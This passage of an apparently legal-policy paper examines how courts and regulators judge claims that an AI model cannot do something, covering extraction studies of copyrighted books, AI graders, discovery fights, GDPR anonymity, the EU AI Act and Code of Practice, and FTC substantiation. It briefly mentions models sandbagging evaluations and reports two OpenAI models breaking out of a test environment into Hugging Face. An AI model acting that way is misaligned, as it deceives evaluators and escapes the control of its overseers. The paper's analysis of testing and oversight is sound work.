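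The summaries may also leak text from the book. Suppose a summary mentions Frodo, "his companion Sam" and a walk "down to the marsh". A capable model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything. If those eight words appear in the book, the method would count them all as memorized, because no five of them appear together in the prompt. Cooper also found that the code Liu and colleagues released contains an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which the paper had not mentioned.

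Running the procedure on books published after the models' training would show how much these problems matter, but the researchers did not run this negative control. They did retrain the models on machine-written stories and test them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent. Cooper points out that the researchers cannot treat 19.4 per cent as almost nothing in a control and as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

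A later version of the paper answers some of these points, though it does not cite the critique. It breaks the coverage down by the length of the matching passages:

| Books used for retraining | Average coverage | From runs of 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murakami's, to test other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| The same author's other books | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

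Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6 per cent as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches. But their table supports Cooper, because more than three-quarters of the coverage comes from runs of fewer than ten words. Runs of 50 words or more cover about 3 per cent of an average book in the first row and less than 1 per cent in the second.

A few books are very different. Such runs cover 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o, and 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. A headline of "up to 69 per cent" would have been much easier to defend than "up to 85–90 per cent".

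The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with outputs that the retrained models had written about unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11.1 per cent. That is well below their main results, so chance alone does not explain them. But the comparison does not measure how much coverage comes from prompts that leak a book's names or events, because the prompts for those outputs described other books.

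Retraining itself also seems to raise the score. Before retraining, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 per cent over all 81 books, even though it received summaries of the right books. Retrained models writing about the wrong books scored higher, perhaps because they had learned to write more like novelists.

Liu and colleagues tested for leaks by checking whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer copied passages. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, they found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that leaks do not explain the long passages, which Cooper never doubted. It does little to rule out leaks as the source of runs of five to nine words, because every summary supplied names and events in order. The three models reproduced the same parts of the same books, but that does not help much either, because all three had received the same summaries and might have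 made the same lucky matches.

The strongest results rest on long matches. In tests of Llama 3.1 405B at several stages, the version without chat training reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row, which neither chance nor a summary could produce.

Cooper's complaint about cost is relevant to a different legal question, whether the model reduces sales of the book. The paper did not report the cost of its experiments, which Cooper estimates at $11,500 to $14,400 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. The result is scattered fragments, and a user needs the book to write the prompts and order the fragments. Few people would choose this over buying the book, so the experiments are weak evidence of lost sales. The cost hardly matters to the question of whether the weights contain *Coraline*.

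An expert could therefore cite the paper to show that retraining can make a model reproduce long passages from certain books, but she should not present the coverage figure as the share of a book that a model has memorized. Cooper has developed competing measurements and may have a professional interest in the dispute, but the figures in the later version support the main objection.

### Language models as graders

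*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a copyright case brought by authors in San Francisco against the AI companies Databricks and Mosaic, raises the question of whether an expert may rely on a chatbot's judgment. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that the defendants want to exclude the plaintiffs' expert, who they say asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and then parroted its answers. The plaintiffs reply that using a language model as a judge is no reason to exclude an expert in such models, according to Mealey's *Expert's LLM-As-Judge Methodology Easily Surpasses Admissibility Bar* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer has not yet ruled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* reports that the hearing has moved from 30 October to 18 December 2026.

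There is a case for using a chatbot to compare outputs with books, because text-matching software misses paraphrases and borrowed plots, and nobody can read a million outputs by hand. But a chatbot that sees only an output and a book can at most judge how similar they are. Without access to the tested model's weights, it cannot tell whether the similarity comes from memorization, chance or the prompt. The opinion in *Mosaic* also covers authors' styles, and a model can imitate a style without storing any particular page.

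The expert can measure the grader's errors by giving it outputs that people have already classified. Let $s$ be the share of real copies that the grader flags, $f$ the share of innocent texts that it flags by mistake, and $q$ the share it flags in the actual test. The estimated share of real copies is then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of real copies ($s$), wrongly flags 2 per cent of texts that aren't copies ($f$), and flags 3 per cent of the outputs in the case. Then about 1.1 per cent of the outputs are real copies, and about two-thirds of the flags are mistakes. If the grader had flagged 2 per cent of the outputs, the model might have copied nothing. Without $s$ and $f$, neither the judge nor the expert can tell from the 3 per cent figure how much the model copied. The expert should also measure $s$ and $f$ on texts like those in the case, since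 a grader that works well on news articles may do badly on poetry.

Grading by a model has to be checked differently from a report written by a chatbot. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case in which a medical billing expert used ChatGPT to draft a report and did not check it. The report was apparently full of false quotations and citations, and the defendants moved to exclude the expert. A reader can check a quotation against its source, but needs error rates to check thousands of grades.

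### Repeating another expert's test

An opponent who doubts a successful extraction will try to repeat it, but a failed attempt may prove little if the model produces the passage only rarely. With open weights, both experts can instead calculate the probability that the model will produce the passage.

Hosted products also change while keeping the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users too much. Two experts who tested "GPT-4o" a week apart could have tested different models. Companies retire old versions too. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own interface soon after researchers extracted books from the model.

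Settings can be equally important. GPT-4o's extra instruction in the *Whack-a-Mole* experiments could have changed its score, and Cooper discovered it only because Liu and colleagues had published their code. To let another expert repeat a test, the first should keep:

- the exact model version, the service used to reach it and the date of each run;
- the complete prompts, including hidden instructions, earlier messages and uploaded files;
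- the decoding settings, any web access and any data used for retraining;
- every output, including failures and refusals;
- the edition of the book and the matching software, or the grader's version and instructions;
- the results for the control texts.

If the company has deleted the model, no one can repeat the test, even with perfect records. A party that expects a dispute should therefore ask the court early to order the company to preserve the weights and filters. Without them, another expert can still use the records to check whether a prompt contained the answer and to grade the saved outputs again.

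### The prompts behind Exhibit J

The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI included Exhibit J, a set of ChatGPT outputs that copied the newspaper's articles. In February 2024, OpenAI responded that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts" (The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*). Two years later, OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Wang to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. It also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). No ruling appears to have been reported.

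A deceptive prompt does not necessarily produce a false positive. If the testers tricked ChatGPT into continuing an article from its first sentence, a long exact copy is still strong evidence that the model memorized the article, though it says little about what ordinary readers do. If the prompt also contained the later paragraphs, ChatGPT could have copied them from the prompt, so the output is not evidence of memorization. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to see the full prompts for the examples in the exhibit.

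OpenAI's case for seeing the Times's failed attempts depends on how the Times uses the exhibit. One genuine extraction is enough to show that the model can reproduce an article, however many attempts failed. But to judge how easily the model copies articles, a court needs to know how many attempts the Times made, because a hundred examples could come from 200 attempts or 2 million.

A California court has protected similar tests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, book authors filed a complaint that included prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise their books, and its answers. OpenAI asked for all their prompts and outputs, including those that did not support their claims. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the court treated the testing as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side usually cannot demand.

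This rule lets lawyers investigate a claim without doing their opponent's research, but also lets them show only the runs that succeeded. The protection is much weaker for an expert who testifies, because American federal rules require her report to disclose the facts and data she considered. A party that wants a court to rely on how often copying occurs should therefore present that evidence through a testifying expert who discloses every run. Otherwise the court should treat the examples only as proof that copying is possible.

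In September 2025, Wang refused to order the Times to give OpenAI its chat logs from ChatExplorer, an AI tool the newspaper used, because OpenAI had not shown that the logs were relevant or that its demand was proportionate (*Opinion & Order*, 2025). A demand for the prompts behind Exhibit J is easier to justify, since those prompts produced the evidence itself.

### Who gets to run the test

A company that hosts its own model controls how outsiders can test it. Liu and colleagues could retrain GPT-4o and Gemini only through services that OpenAI and Google provide. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a code for "recitation", so Google's filter lowered some of Gemini's scores. A claimant with similarly limited access may have to learn about the system from the company's employees. In New York, the plaintiffs questioned John Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's chosen witness on regurgitation, and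 then asked for more time with Monaco and more evidence, according to Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2026).

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If that is true, the publishers were designing tests from outside the company while OpenAI could have looked up some of the answers. OpenAI disputes their account of how it handled the evidence.

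Open weights remove most of these obstacles, since both sides can test identical copies without permission. For a closed model, a court can order the company to give the other side's expert supervised access, with the filter off if the dispute is about the weights. The company can fairly ask for limits that protect its trade secrets, but it should not be able to choose the prompts or see the results before the expert reports them.

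A court can also appoint its own expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows this in the United States, though judges seldom use it. English courts can direct the parties to share one expert. A neutral expert has less reason to stop at a convenient result, and a company may trust her with access that it would refuse a rival's consultant. But she can still make technical mistakes, and they may go unnoticed if no other expert can repeat her work. The parties should therefore be able to propose prompts and controls before she starts, and to see all her records afterwards.

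Criminal law is the obstacle to testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children. Making such an image is an offence in the UK even if a computer generates it, so a company cannot lawfully enter 10,000 prompts and count the successes. American federal law has no general exemption for safety testing either. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether models can produce this material.

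Without such permission, an expert must rely on indirect evidence. She can check whether an image generator makes sexual images of adults and whether it makes ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but this does not prove that it will. If it cannot make sexual images of anyone, even after serious attempts, the operator's claim is much stronger. She can also examine whether the developer removed sexual images from the training data.

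Keeping an illegal image may itself be a crime, so the usual advice to keep every output does not work here. An authorised tester could record the prompts, settings and counts, and leave the images to the authorities. An operator that has run no direct test should say so in court. Otherwise, the court may take "We know of no successful attempts" to be the result of a test, when nobody was allowed to run one.

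## How regulators treat claims of inability

Where the law forbids a test, or nobody has run one, a court must decide on the remaining evidence. A regulator often has more options. Depending on its powers, it can order a company to test a product, run its own tests, make the company prove its claim, allow the product on conditions, and reopen the question when someone finds a new attack. Courts can do some of this too, but only to settle a dispute between particular parties, while a regulator can put the same question to every developer each time a new model appears.

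### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data (information about an identifiable person) but not anonymous information. A developer that trained a model on personal data therefore has a strong reason to claim that nobody can extract that data from the model. If the claim is true, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, though it still applies to any personal data that users type in.

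The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out the test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Authorities must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. What is reasonably likely depends on factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

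This test does not require extraction to be impossible. If the best available method would yield a patient's address once in a trillion attempts, the model could still pass.

The test is also strict because the likelihood must be insignificant for *any* person whose data the developer used, not just low on average. Suppose a company trains a model on records about 10 million people, then tries to extract the data of 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and gets nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 per cent of the 10 million, or 10,000 people, could still be exposed, so the result does not show that the likelihood is insignificant for everyone.

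Evidence about how the developer built the model can help to fill this gap. The EDPB lists the choice of sources, the removal of personal data before training, and training methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can affect the model much. Slightly simplified, the training has this property at strength $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

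$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S],$$

where $M(D)$ is the model that results from training on $D$. Suppose an attacker would have one chance in a million of working out a patient's phone number from a model trained without her record. Adding the record raises that chance to at most 2.7 in a million if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but the limit is 2.2 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 10. A company that reports using differential privacy without giving $\varepsilon$ has therefore said very little. The guarantee also weakens for a person who appears in many records.

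The European Data Protection Board accepts that output filters can make personal data harder to obtain through queries. But filters may do nothing against a person with direct access to the model, and authorities must consider that kind of access too. Authorities may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

The EDPB is equally cautious about failed attacks, saying that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The developer should document who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, the authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

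Later developments may help some companies. In July 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that a product may fall outside the GDPR even if it is built on a model that is not anonymous, provided its safeguards make extraction of personal data sufficiently unlikely. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data in which codes replace names are not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because some recipients have no means of identifying the people. By the same reasoning, a model might be anonymous for one company and not for another. That would not help much with downloadable weights, since some people who download them will have the skill and motive to attack them.

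### Arguing that a large model poses no systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

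The provider can then claim that its model is an exception. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". If the provider does not demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) place the burden of proof on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's size and design, its training data and methods, and the tools it is expected to use. Forecasts matter because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and so may be arguing about the limits of a model that nobody can test yet.

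Safeguards do not count at this stage. In the Commission's view, a model that refuses dangerous requests or runs behind a filter can still pose a systemic risk, although the provider can later cite those safeguards to show that it has reduced the risk. This seems right, because the classification determines who has to test their safeguards thoroughly, and a provider could otherwise use untested safeguards to avoid that duty.

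Under Article 52, a provider needs to claim only that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, even if the model can do a great deal. Low benchmark scores therefore help the provider, even when they are low because testing did not bring out the model's full abilities. The Commission should ask how hard the provider tried to get high scores.

The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments for an exemption. If the Commission grants one, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse a decision that rested on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

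Outsiders may never learn why the Commission accepted a claim. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that kept other models off the list. No decision on such an argument appears to have been published.

### What the Code of Practice asks of the tests

Providers must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

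Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. At a minimum, the testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must give the model the kind of tools it will have in actual use.

Matching a misuser can involve giving the model as many attempts at a task as the misuser could make. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' published tests with the Code, mentions results in which a model had five attempts at each task. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts has a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Five attempts would be too few if a likely misuser could try 100 times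 and recognise the correct answer.

The Code also includes measures to keep testers from mistaking a model's refusals for inability. Under these measures, testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower its scores. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

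The company must then add a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring a false-negative rate. For example, if a developer's last three models turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated, it should leave a wider margin for the fourth.

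The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a tenth of the outputs were refusals wrongly scored as failures, five random samples would include none of them 59 per cent of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

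Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A company can skip this if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on "light-weight benchmarks". The earlier model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore rely on a weak test of an old model to avoid outside testing of a new one. The exception should matter little for the most capable new models, which score well above those of early 2025.

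### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing to supply information can itself lead to a fine.

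The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

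The Commission will still depend heavily on what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

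Yicai also reports that from 2 December 2026 the Act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. Claims about what an image filter blocks, like those in the dispute over Grok, may therefore come before AI Act regulators as well.

### A face-recognition system that no photo could fool

American consumer protection law requires a company to have evidence for what it says about the limits of its product, though it does not require the company to say anything about them. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against IntelliVision, a developer of facial recognition software. One of the company's claims was that its anti-spoofing technology ensured that nobody could trick the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this.

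Under the FTC's substantiation standard, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence that takes depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If IntelliVision had no reasonable basis when it claimed its software could not be fooled, it broke the rule even if the claim was true. The FTC therefore did not have to find a photograph that fooled the software.

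If authors sue over a model that neither side has tested properly, the authors will probably lose. But if the company advertises that the model "cannot reproduce copyrighted books", regulators will hold the lack of proper testing against the company.

IntelliVision settled, so no court examined the allegations. The FTC made the order final in January 2025. It bars the company from making claims about how well its software detects spoofing unless it has relied on "competent and reliable testing", and requires it to keep records of the tests. The order binds only IntelliVision, but the substantiation rule applies to other advertisers too.

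Suppose a company holds 300 printed photographs up to its camera and none fools the software. The rule of three puts the success rate of similar photographs below about 1 per cent. The result does not cover a video on a phone or a silicone mask. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for such tests, testers report errors separately for each type of fake, so that good results against easy fakes cannot hide bad results against a harder one. The company could safely advertise that none of 300 printed photographs fooled its software, but not that the software cannot be fooled.

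The FTC can also reopen an order in a company's favour. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

### What California and New York require developers to disclose

State laws on the most capable models rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the texts of the two laws as substantially identical.

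California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, such as serious help with a biological weapon, and how they review the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" the model. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

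The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, and developers must report on the risks of that use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Employees may also have access to versions without the usual safeguards, so a statement about what the public product cannot do may be wrong about the internal version.

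Neither law requires a regulator to repeat a developer's tests. Both require a company to follow its own plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that there is "no minimum standard" for the plan. A company that promises thorough elicitation and falls short may therefore break the law, even though it might have complied by promising and running only a brief test, so cautious lawyers have a reason to promise less.

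Disclosure rules still have some effect. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a weak test might therefore avoid a penalty, whereas the FTC's standard requires evidence even when a company is sincere. Publication also lets researchers and rival companies look for gaps, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

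### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

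One reason was a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A higher score on a written plan does not prove that anyone could carry it out, but Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. It added classifiers to block a narrow range of dangerous answers and strengthened its defences against theft of the weights. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards, so it still accepted a claim of inability for that model.

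For Opus 4, the safety argument now depended on the safeguards. The important evidence was how often the classifiers missed a dangerous answer and how easily users could get around them, and no longer how often the model failed at dangerous tasks. The decision was also voluntary, because Anthropic had written the policy and could change it. It issued a third version in February 2026.

In a more recent case, tests did find the capability. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because general release would have accelerated attacks on major operating systems and browsers. For biology, the company ran a trial with a version of the model without refusal safeguards, so refusals should not have lowered the estimate of what it could do.

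### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What it requires | Who must show it | Effort the claim must withstand | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An insignificant chance of obtaining any person's data | The company responsible for the data | All means reasonably likely to be used, including direct access | Until better attacks or wider access change the answer |
| AI Act, Article 52 | Evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, usually because it falls short of the most advanced models | The provider | No fixed amount of elicitation | Until the facts change substantially or the Commission designates the model |
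| EU Code of Practice | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | The signatory, normally with outside evaluators | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches likely misusers | Throughout the model's life, with updates |
| FTC substantiation | A reasonable basis for the claim | The advertiser | What experts consider reasonable for such a claim | Each time the company makes the claim |
| California and New York | Disclosure of the assessments, and compliance with the company's own plan | The large developer | Whatever its plan promises | Until the next release or scheduled report |

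The same evidence can therefore be enough under one regime and not under another. A well-tested output filter could justify an advertising claim about a chatbot and help to show acceptable risk under the Code. It would not keep the model off the Commission's list, and it would do little to show that downloadable weights are anonymous.

Statements made under one regime can also cause problems under another. If a provider tells the Commission that its model falls well short of the best but advertises it as being as capable as any rival, at least one of the two claims needs better evidence.

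## Who should bear the risk of error, and how a finding should be worded

Regulators and courts ask for different amounts of evidence partly because their mistakes have different costs. A decision-maker can accept an inability claim although the model has the ability, or reject the claim although the model lacks it. Let $L$ be the loss from wrongly accepting the claim, $G$ the loss from wrongly rejecting it, and $q$ the probability that it is true, given all the evidence. Accepting has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$ and rejecting has one of $qG$, so accepting is the cheaper choice when

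$$(1-q)L < qG \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If wrongly accepting the claim and wrongly rejecting it would cause equal losses, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly accepting it would cause nine times the loss, the threshold is 90 per cent.

In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, Page (1983) derived an equivalent rule for hazardous chemicals. In the paper's example, a mother sues over an anti-nausea drug that may have caused her child's birth defects. The drug gives 10 million women relief worth $300 million, but if it is harmful it also injures 1,000 children, at a cost of $1 billion. Wrongly clearing the drug therefore costs society $700 million, the cost of the injuries less the value of the relief, while wrongly condemning it costs $300 million in lost relief. To minimise expected losses, a court would clear the drug only if it was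 at least 70 per cent likely to be harmless. The mother's claim is for $1 million, so an error in either direction costs one of the parties that amount, and a judge who considered only them would set the threshold at 50 per cent.

### A copyright claim and a biological weapon

Suppose an author sues a developer for $150,000, and the developer replies that its model cannot reproduce her book. A mistaken finding either way would leave one side $150,000 worse off than it should be, so the threshold for accepting the developer's claim is a 50 per cent probability that it is true.

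The author might also ask the court to order the developer to withdraw the model. If the model can reproduce her book, refusing the order costs her, say, another $150,000. If it cannot, granting the order needlessly costs the developer and its customers $10 million. The court should therefore grant the order only if it is more than 98.5 per cent sure that the model can reproduce the book. It could reasonably award her the damages but refuse the order on the same evidence.

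In the second example, a developer says its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and therefore wants to release it without extra safeguards. Assume that, if the claim is false, the release adds a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1 billion. If the claim is true and a regulator rejects it, the developer spends $10 million on safeguards it did not need. The threshold is $1{,}000/1{,}010$, or 99 per cent.

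If the model was as likely as not to have the ability before testing, and testers who can recover nine in ten hidden abilities find nothing, the probability that it lacks the ability rises to 91 per cent. That is enough for the author's damages claim but not for the release. To reach 99 per cent, the testers would have to be able to recover 99 in 100 hidden abilities. To demonstrate that rate, by the rule of three, they would need to recover about 300 planted abilities without a miss. Other evidence can lower the recovery rate they need. If filtering the training data had already reduced the chance of the ability to 10 per cent, a recovery rate of 91 per cent would be enough to reach 99 per cent.

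The threshold also depends on what the regulator will do if it rejects the claim. If its only alternative to release is withholding a model worth $1 billion to its users, $G$ equals $L$ and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The same doubt can justify cheap safeguards without justifying a ban. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Opus 4.

Nobody can measure the 1 per cent added chance of an attack, which is the formula's obvious weakness. If the chance is 10 per cent, the threshold for releasing the model without safeguards is 99.9 per cent, and if it is one in 10,000, the threshold is 50 per cent. The formula cannot settle a dispute over that chance, but the parties can use it to see that they disagree about the danger and not about the tests.

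Page also warns judges against simply adopting the more credible side's figure. Suppose the developer's expert puts the chance that the model has the ability at 0.5 per cent, a critic puts it at 30 per cent, and the regulator gives the expert 60 per cent of the weight and the critic 40 per cent. The regulator's estimate should be about 12 per cent, which is far too high for release. If it instead adopted the expert's 0.5 per cent, it would approve the release.

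### Why civil courts keep one standard

Civil courts seldom calculate such a threshold. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confining a man to a psychiatric hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary dispute over money, society has little interest in who wins, so the parties share that risk roughly equally. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence for confinement because a mistake would harm the individual much more than the state. American law therefore considers the harm an error would cause when setting the standard for a whole class of cases, rather than in each lawsuit.

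In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann wrote that English law has only one civil standard of proof, and described fact-finding as "a binary system". An alleged fact counts as true if a party shows that it is more likely than not, and as false otherwise. In *S-B (Children)* (2009), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a judge must not demand stronger proof because an allegation is grave, even when the question is which parent injured a baby. It also held that predictions of future harm to a child must rest on proven facts. If judges applied the same approach to AI, they would disregard a 10 per cent chance that a model can help build a weapon, while a regulator could treat that chance as decisive.

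A fixed standard has the advantage that the parties know it in advance and nobody has to put a price on a life or a novel. It also stops a large developer from arguing that authors must meet a higher standard because the company has more to lose. Page objects that a ruling affects more people than the two parties, since other companies learn from it what they can get away with. In AI cases, too, other developers have less reason to run a good test if a court accepts a weak one. But a judge who hears evidence from one author and one company is badly placed to estimate the effect on everyone else.

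*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) argues that "more likely than not" should mean comparing the probabilities of rival accounts, rather than requiring a probability above 50 per cent. Suppose a judge gives a 40 per cent chance to the authors' account that a model can print most of a book, 35 per cent to the developer's account that it can print only a sentence or two, and 25 per cent to something in between. The authors would lose under the usual reading because 40 per cent is below the threshold, but they would win under Cheng's because their account is the most probable of the three.

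### Adjusting the burden, the remedy and the conditions

Legislators can change who has to prove a point. The EU's new product liability directive (Council of the EU, 2024) applies to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not copyright. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a court must presume that a product is defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes the point excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. DataGuidance adds that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish this difficulty. A company could therefore have to prove that its chatbot was not defective.

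The directive also contains a defence that amounts to a claim about what testers could not do. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the company's own staff knew. If a published method would have revealed the defect, the company cannot rely on thousands of failed attempts to find it with an older one. EU countries may withdraw this defence for specific types of product.

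Judges have more freedom over remedies. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute over the supply of surgical staplers, wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, only if

$$P \times H_p > (1-P) \times H_d.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the claimant will win at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The formula is another form of the cost-of-error threshold. An author with a 30 per cent chance of winning, who would suffer $500,000 of irreparable harm, could get an order that makes the developer keep a filter running at a cost of $50,000, because 30 per cent of $500,000 ($150,000) is more than 70 per cent of $50,000 ($35,000), but she could not get an order that costs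 the developer $10 million.

Posner said the formula summarizes what judges already consider and was "not offered as a new legal standard". Judge Will disagreed in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*. He called the method novel and "intellectually diverting", and preferred the traditional factors. The traditional factors also include the balance of harms and the claimant's chance of success, so the disagreement is mostly about whether judges should multiply them.

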